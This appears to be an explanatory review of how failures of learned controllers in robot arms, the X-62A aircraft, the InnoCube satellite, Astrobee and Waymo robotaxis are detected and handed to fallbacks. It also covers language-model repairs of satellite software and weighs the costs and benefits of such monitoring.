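Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a simulator to find out which alarms were worth acting on. They restored a robot and its surroundings to an earlier moment and tried something different, 128,340 times in all. They compared the results of letting the controller continue with those of running a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, puts down anything it is holding and pulls back before the controller resumes.

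The controller failed in 66 of the 481 runs. Only 14 of these failures included a saved moment from which continuing would probably have worked. Also allowing the scripted recovery raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response had a good chance at any saved moment, so an earlier alarm could have reduced wasted time but not rescued the attempt. The script could also do harm. With a deliberately weakened controller, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the controller continued, but only 41 if the robot used the script.

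They also calculated whether stopping at each alarm and restarting the task would save resources, assuming that a restart uses ten times the resources of a typical successful run. The progress monitor detected most failures, but so late that stopping saved only 87 steps on average, equivalent to about 0.09 restarts. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts because it ended a run that would have succeeded. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. The monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 1% or less to save resources overall. At its actual rate of 7.25%, each completed task used about 28% more resources than it would have without a monitor.

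None of the monitors clearly saved money in the two main sets of runs. Triggering the scripted recovery instead of a restart cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving. Monitoring saved money in three of six tests with weakened controllers, which failed more often.

These results are discouraging for factory robots that fail by running out of time. They are less informative about safety, because the calculation counts only the time lost to a failure. If a failure could injure someone, a monitor might be worth having even with many false alarms, under the same condition that applies to any takeover.

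*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* reports more favourable results. In 30,000 live simulated runs with three controllers, only 29 failures occurred without an alarm. But a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have missed no failures, so this number doesn't show how many of the interventions were necessary.

Robots sometimes recover without help, so an intervention can easily get too much credit. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measures how often controllers for a small, inexpensive robot arm recover from their own mistakes. The best did so 31% of the time and the worst 3%, but the samples are small. One controller recovered in 2 of 31 opportunities. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) finds in one comparison that about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. An experiment without a control group of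 runs with no intervention would have credited the corrector with all the apparent rescues.

Podolinsky and colleagues had no such group, because they only demonstrated recovery. In one example with a real robot, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom. The monitor paused the controller, a correction moved the arm towards the mushroom, and the controller then picked it up. VLA-TuG can also indicate what kind of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp, which could help choose the correction. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often this worked.

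### Repairs written by language models

A language model can write a new response to a fault, whereas a fallback chooses from responses that engineers prepared in advance. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to repair ordinary satellite software, not learned controllers. The models run on the ground, where they read the source code and the satellites' reports, then choose whether to restart a program, restore its settings or rewrite part of it. Rewritten code has to pass tests on the ground before SatMend sends it to the satellite, which checks it again after installation.

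SatMend also uses a map of which programs depend on which others, so it can allow for a healthy program raising an alarm because something it relies on has failed. Livingstone 2 used a model of the hardware in much the same way to trace several alarms to one cause.

Luo and colleagues tested SatMend on simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites. The programs came from F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software, and ran on a ground computer with simulated radio links. Each test lasted ten minutes and began with 90 seconds of ground contact remaining. SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty programs, while the best of four other language-model methods restored 124.

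The 224 programs were copies, and the researchers had inserted only five different faults among them. Once SatMend had repaired one version of a program, it could send the repair to every satellite that used it. The result therefore shows that SatMend distributes repairs well, but is little evidence of how many different faults it could fix. Each method also produced only one repair plan per test, although language models can give different answers to the same problem.

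A conventional table of prepared responses restored only 36 programs, all in the three tests where the gateway satellite worked. In those tests, it fixed every fault that a restart or a change of settings could fix. In the other three, a broken gateway cut off the rest of the group and the table restored nothing. The language models' advantage was that they could rewrite code, including the gateway's.

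Timing mattered nearly as much as the repairs themselves. SatMend sends each repair as soon as it is ready. When Luo and colleagues made it wait until all the code was ready, the number of restored programs in one test fell from 32 to 8 because the satellites had moved out of contact.

The tests serve as a run-time monitor here, since they determine whether a satellite receives code that nobody has fully reviewed. Luo and colleagues knew what each program should do, so they could write tests for it. A repair for an unforeseen fault might pass every existing test and still be wrong.

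### When the controller and its monitor fail together

A monitor is least useful when it fails in the same cases as the controller. *RESETTLE* (2026), which triggers a recovery when a controller's sampled movements disagree, includes several examples. In one, a bowl was caught against a drawer and the controller kept pushing. In another, the robot picked up the wrong object. Both times the sampled movements were similar, so the monitor did not trigger a recovery. All of the samples came from one network, so their agreement was little evidence that the movements were correct, as with the two frozen vanes on the Lufthansa flight.

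Monitors that read internal features have a related weakness, because a network that mistakes one cup for another may produce features just like those of a successful run. A separate vision-language model offers some independence, but often less than it seems, because many VLAs were built from vision-language models and the monitor usually sees the same camera images. Checks based on physical limits or separate sensors are more independent, but they can't show that the robot has picked up the wrong cup.

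The monitor and the controller can also share gaps in their training data. On simulated tasks from its training, VLA-TuG detected an average of 68% of failures in time, over the same range of false-alarm rates. The average fell to 39% when the tasks required a skill missing from the monitor's training. These tasks were new to the monitor but not necessarily to the controller. In deployment, a task could be new to both, and the controller would then fail more often just as the monitor became less reliable.

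A small share of unusual tasks can therefore cause most of the missed failures. Suppose that 2% of a robot's tasks are unusual. The controller fails on 1% of the ordinary tasks and 30% of the unusual ones, and the monitor detects 90% of the failures on ordinary tasks but only 40% of those on unusual tasks. In 10,000 tasks, the monitor misses about 10 failures on ordinary tasks and 36 on unusual ones. It misses 29% of all failures, although a test with only ordinary tasks would have given a miss rate of 10%. Even if the monitor detected every failure on ordinary tasks, it would still miss the 36 on unusual tasks, so engineers would gain more by testing it on conditions that neither network has seen.

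## Learned controllers in service

Robotaxis already carry paying passengers using largely learned software. Aircraft and spacecraft with learned controllers are still being tested. Machine-learning programs have flown the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter. The University of Würzburg has used a neural network to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, and the US Naval Research Laboratory has used one to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot, inside the International Space Station. These machines are mostly monitored by people or simple limit checks, rather than by learned failure detectors like those in the robot-arm experiments.

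| System | What is learned | What watches it | What takes over | Who can intervene | Published interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Combat manoeuvres | Two pilots and flight limits | A pilot | The pilots on board | None in 21 test flights |
| InnoCube | Commands to the reaction wheels | Limits on wheel speed, torque and rotation | An idle state | Operators, when in contact | None |
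| Astrobee | Force and torque | A check on position error | The standard controller | A human operator | One in eight manoeuvres |
| Waymo robotaxis | Recognising road users, predicting their movements, parts of planning | Self-checks | Pulling over or stopping | Remote staff, mostly by giving advice | No figures |

### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

DARPA, the US defence research agency, started flying learned control programs on the X-62A aircraft in December 2022. The programs had practised air combat in billions of simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, and engineers added these before the live flights. Training improves only what is scored, so scoring a program on winning dogfights does not discourage turns that would break the wings.

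In 2023 the agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent independently but did not have to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) also reports that the pilots never had to take over, and gives a total of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Accounts differ on whether these 21 flights include the dogfights.

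Even 21 flights without a takeover are consistent with a true takeover rate of up to 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The flights also did not all test the same controller. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers changing the software overnight and flying the new version the next morning, and Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes in total. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the early flights but some differences from the simulations.

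Test conditions also remove many hazards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a planned formation flight with a neural network in control. Run-time assurance software would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The aircraft would fly only in good visibility and high enough to rule out hitting the ground, and engineers would simulate every scenario first. A controller that needs no intervention under these conditions may still need it in others.

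The agents have since taken on harder tasks. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes tests in which pilots used a tablet to hand over control and stood by to take it back. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* reports that, for the same tests, students at the Air Force's test pilot school helped develop algorithms that measure how closely real flights match the simulations. The difference between flight and simulation works like a residual for the whole controller, and a large one would be a warning to engineers that the simulated training no longer applies.

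In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The agent locked on to the target, a task people had done in the dogfights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16, whose pilot can switch between human and AI control. These accounts omit how often a pilot took over, so they add little to the evidence on reliability.

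### A filter on the pilot's commands

A pilot can recognise many kinds of trouble but needs time to react. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster safeguard, a filter called Guardrails that adjusts commands before the aircraft carries them out. The researchers tested it on the X-62A.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a prepared fallback manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, over the next T seconds. It then calculates the smallest safety margin from the aircraft's current state x:

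h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

φ_b(θ, x) is the aircraft's state after θ seconds of the fallback, and h is the margin to the operating limit. h_b is zero or more if the aircraft ends up in a condition that the fallback can maintain indefinitely. As long as h_I is also zero or more, the fallback can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, and a diving aircraft at 9,000 feet would level off at 5,300 if it began the fallback now. Its margin is 300 feet, measured from the altitude where it would level off, not from its current altitude. The calculation defines the same kind of recoverable states as ordinary run-time assurance, but the software computes them during the flight instead of storing them beforehand.

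Guardrails also takes control gradually. It blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, using a weight λ that ranges from 0 (pilot only) to 1 (fallback only) and rises as the aircraft approaches a limit. The pilot therefore keeps some control for longer than with an abrupt switch.

In 14 scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is a more demanding test than waiting for a well-behaved controller to make a mistake. But the filter supervised a human, whose commands may differ from those of a malfunctioning neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related filter to supervise a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

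Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force tested improved safety rules for autonomous aircraft in April 2026, but does not say how often the rules were triggered.

### InnoCube's safety cage

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes its learned attitude controller, a small neural network trained entirely in simulation. Once a second, the network reads the satellite's attitude error, rotation, wheel speeds and magnetic field, then commands three reaction wheels. It first rotated the real satellite on 30 October 2025.

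A separate program called the Safety Cage runs alongside the controller. Hard limits restrict wheel speed and torque regardless of the network's output. If the satellite rotates faster than 20° a second about any axis, the Safety Cage turns the controller off and leaves the satellite idle until an operator resets it. Idling is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power while tumbling. On a satellite with panels on only one side, the same fallback could drain the batteries.

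Djebko and colleagues report that no experiment triggered the Safety Cage, which is good news about the controller but means that no real failure has tested the cage in orbit. Each unsupervised experiment also lasted at most 15 minutes.

The controller kept working despite faults in the wheels. Some wheels took up to 20 seconds to respond after the satellite switched them on, and their measured speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. In one series of seven turns, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle within 1° of its target, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. None of this crossed a safety limit. A limit check can't distinguish a slow wheel from a poor command, and here engineers had to find the wheel problems in the telemetry. Model-based diagnosis would be more useful for this kind of fault, because the wheels are ordinary hardware with known behaviour.

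In two series totalling 13 turns, the learned controller reached the 1° target every time, while the satellite's conventional controller did so five times. The comparison favours the network, because engineers had trained it to reach that target and tuned the conventional controller for a mission that needed much less precision. The satellite also calculated its attitude from gyroscopes alone, so the tests did not include errors like the wrong bias estimate on Hitomi. A faulty gyroscope could cause the controller to steer wrongly and prevent the Safety Cage from detecting a fast rotation. The limits on the wheels would then matter most, because they restrict how fast the satellite can spin regardless of the gyroscope readings.

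### A handover on the space station

Astrobee is a robot about 30 centimetres across that moves by blowing air with fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned controller flew it for about seven minutes on 27 May 2025. The controller calculated the force and torque needed to reach each new position, and no astronaut assisted it during the flight.

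When Astrobee first tried to dock, its position error grew beyond a threshold engineers had set. Its onboard software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground lost the robot's signal.

This is the only handover in the published accounts of these tests that was triggered by a real problem. One intervention in eight manoeuvres is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, so it is almost no guide to how often the controller would need help. But the whole sequence worked on a real machine, without anyone on board or on the ground having to notice the problem first.

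Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect that Astrobee misjudged its position because of the station's movement. The fallback was the standard controller, which relies on the same position estimate, so it may have had the same fault that triggered the switch. Holding still was probably easier than docking, and a small fan-driven robot can do little damage if it drifts. A larger spacecraft close to another one would need a fallback that could move it away safely even if its position estimate were wrong.

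### Robotaxis and their remote staff

A robotaxi checks whether its sensors, computers, steering and brakes are working, and whether it is still in the area and weather it was designed for. If it cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or, failing that, by stopping in its lane. These self-checks are good at finding a failed sensor but less useful when every component works and the software has misunderstood the scene.

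A working car can request help from a person when it can't resolve how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and completed over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo's staff answer questions and make suggestions, while the car steers and brakes itself. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but Waymo said they had never done so on US roads. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

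No company has published how often its cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report critical of the industry, and all of them refused to answer. An earlier letter from his office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who claimed to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two counts may cover different events, but public data don't show whether they do.

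Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the staff time available for the average ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride. The average could exceed that only if one person helped several cars at once. The limit is consistent with either a brief question on most rides or a long problem on a few.

Remote staff can also cause errors. They and the cars were supposed to check each other, and the companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

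Stopping can also be unsafe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service. In 2023, the city's fire department had already recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. The Cruise collision showed that a car can also do harm by moving when it should stay still.

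The power cut also shows why an average staffing ratio can mislead. If 300 of Waymo's 3,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each answer took two minutes, 70 people would need about ten minutes to answer them all. The same 300 requests spread over a day would cause almost no delay. Because the cars run the same software, one event can cause the same problem in hundreds of them, so the risk from one car stopping depends on how many others are stopping nearby.

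### The value of monitoring, term by term

The net value of onboard diagnosis was N × s × u × d × r × G − C − W × H. The same terms apply to a learned controller, except that they cover the controller's failures instead of hardware faults.

The number of failures, N, is probably higher for learned controllers, at least at first. Spacecraft in JPL's records averaged eight months between safe modes, while Astrobee's learned controller needed a fallback within seven minutes. More failures give a monitor more chances to help, until engineers improve the controller.

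The share of failures that a monitor covers, s, depends on what counts as a failure. InnoCube's rotation limit covers fast spins from any cause, even an unforeseen one. No limit on speed or steering would have covered the school bus case, because the car was physically under control.

Some failures need no new protection because existing safeguards already handle them, which lowers u. An engineer can also avoid the learned controller's failures by using a conventional controller instead. In the published tests, Astrobee's standard controller was more accurate than the learned one. A monitor that makes a learned controller safe is worth adding only if the learned controller does something better than the conventional one, such as handling situations that nobody can write rules for.

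Diagnostic accuracy, d, is likely to be lower for a learned controller. A technician can check whether a valve is stuck, but a controller's failure may have no such definite label. Chapin and colleagues had the telemetry and video of the failed docking and still could not identify the cause. Without reliable labels, engineers can't easily train a detector to recognise a type of failure or measure the detector's accuracy. A handover can work without a diagnosis, but choosing the best repair or preventing the next failure usually requires one.

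The probability that a repair works, r, may be the most important term. A spare copy of the network does not help, so the repair has to come from something different, such as a pilot, a conventional controller or a safe idle state. In the earlier spacecraft example, d was 0.8 and r was 0.5. If a learned controller fails ten times as often and d falls to 0.5, the benefit is about six times as large. But if the fallback also shares the controller's weaknesses and works only one time in ten, the benefit is only 25% higher than in the original example.

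Part of the cost, C, now recurs, because a monitor that reads a network's internal features may need a new threshold whenever engineers retrain the network. To limit false alarms to 5% with the conformal method, they need at least 19 successful runs of the new version. The X-62A team, which changed its software overnight, would have needed a new set of runs almost every day. A physical limit stays valid after retraining, though engineers still have to test it with the new network. Changing the limits can also lead to more training. When InnoCube's operators tightened the safety limits after launch, Djebko and colleagues trained the network for another billion simulated steps so that it would stay well within them.

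A large fleet can spread this cost. If checking the monitor cost $300,000 per update, with four updates a year, the annual bill would be $400 per car for a fleet of 3,000 but $1.2 million for a single satellite. A fleet also collects evidence faster. To show with 95% confidence that a new version makes unnecessary stops less than once in a million miles, engineers need three million miles without an unnecessary stop. Waymo's fleet drives that far in just over five days, while one of its cars would take about 43 years. Engineers would still need a reliable way to decide which stops were unnecessary, and an update with an undetected flaw would reach thousands of cars.

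The harm from wrong actions, W × H, depends mostly on the fallback. A false alarm on InnoCube would end a short experiment early. On Astrobee, it would require another docking attempt. A robotaxi that stops for no reason may block an ambulance or be hit from behind, so its monitor needs a much lower false-alarm rate to meet the condition for a worthwhile takeover.

### Detection, handover and self-modification

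The evidence is strongest for detecting that a machine has crossed a physical limit and weaker for detecting bad decisions, a task robotaxi companies still leave partly to people.

Some evidence also supports handing control to a prepared fallback. Astrobee did this once under real conditions, and Guardrails repeatedly took partial control from a pilot. F-16s in regular service carry a system that takes control if the pilot is not avoiding a crash, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved lives. That system flies a fixed manoeuvre and takes over from a person rather than a neural network, but it shows that automatic handover can be useful outside a test programme.

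No comparable evidence supports a controller that repairs itself by changing its own network during operation. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents and InnoCube's network on the ground, then loaded the new versions. The NF-15B's network did learn in flight, with mixed effects on the aircraft's handling. Self-modification would also undermine the monitor, because each change to the network could invalidate the monitor's threshold before anyone had collected new test runs. If self-modification ever becomes useful, the monitor and fallback would have to remain outside the part that changes.

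### When no human can respond in time

Human reaction time limits supervision, and better training can't remove that limit. In the X-62A dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to recognise and correct a mistake. The pilots were a better safeguard against problems that developed more slowly.

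Pilots may also be unable to act. Singletary and colleagues explain that hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. When the F-16's software predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The response is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, so the software doesn't have to determine which.

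Remote staff have even less time. Waymo's average delay to its overseas staff is 250 milliseconds each way. If a person needs two more seconds to understand the scene, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 34 metres before the answer arrives. Robotaxis therefore have to avoid collisions by themselves, and remote assistance suits cars that have already slowed or stopped. Some companies told Markey's office that their cars move to a minimal risk condition if the connection is too slow, which is sensible as long as the cars can do so without remote advice.

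Operators also can't intervene while a spacecraft is landing or entering orbit. If a learned controller flew such a manoeuvre, its fallback would have to complete it. The fallback could use more fuel or land farther from the target, but it would need its own way of estimating position in case the main one had caused the problem. During these few minutes, giving the software full authority to carry out a prepared response is easier to justify than making it wait for permission. Once the spacecraft is stable, people have time to investigate, so there is much less reason to let the software keep that authority.
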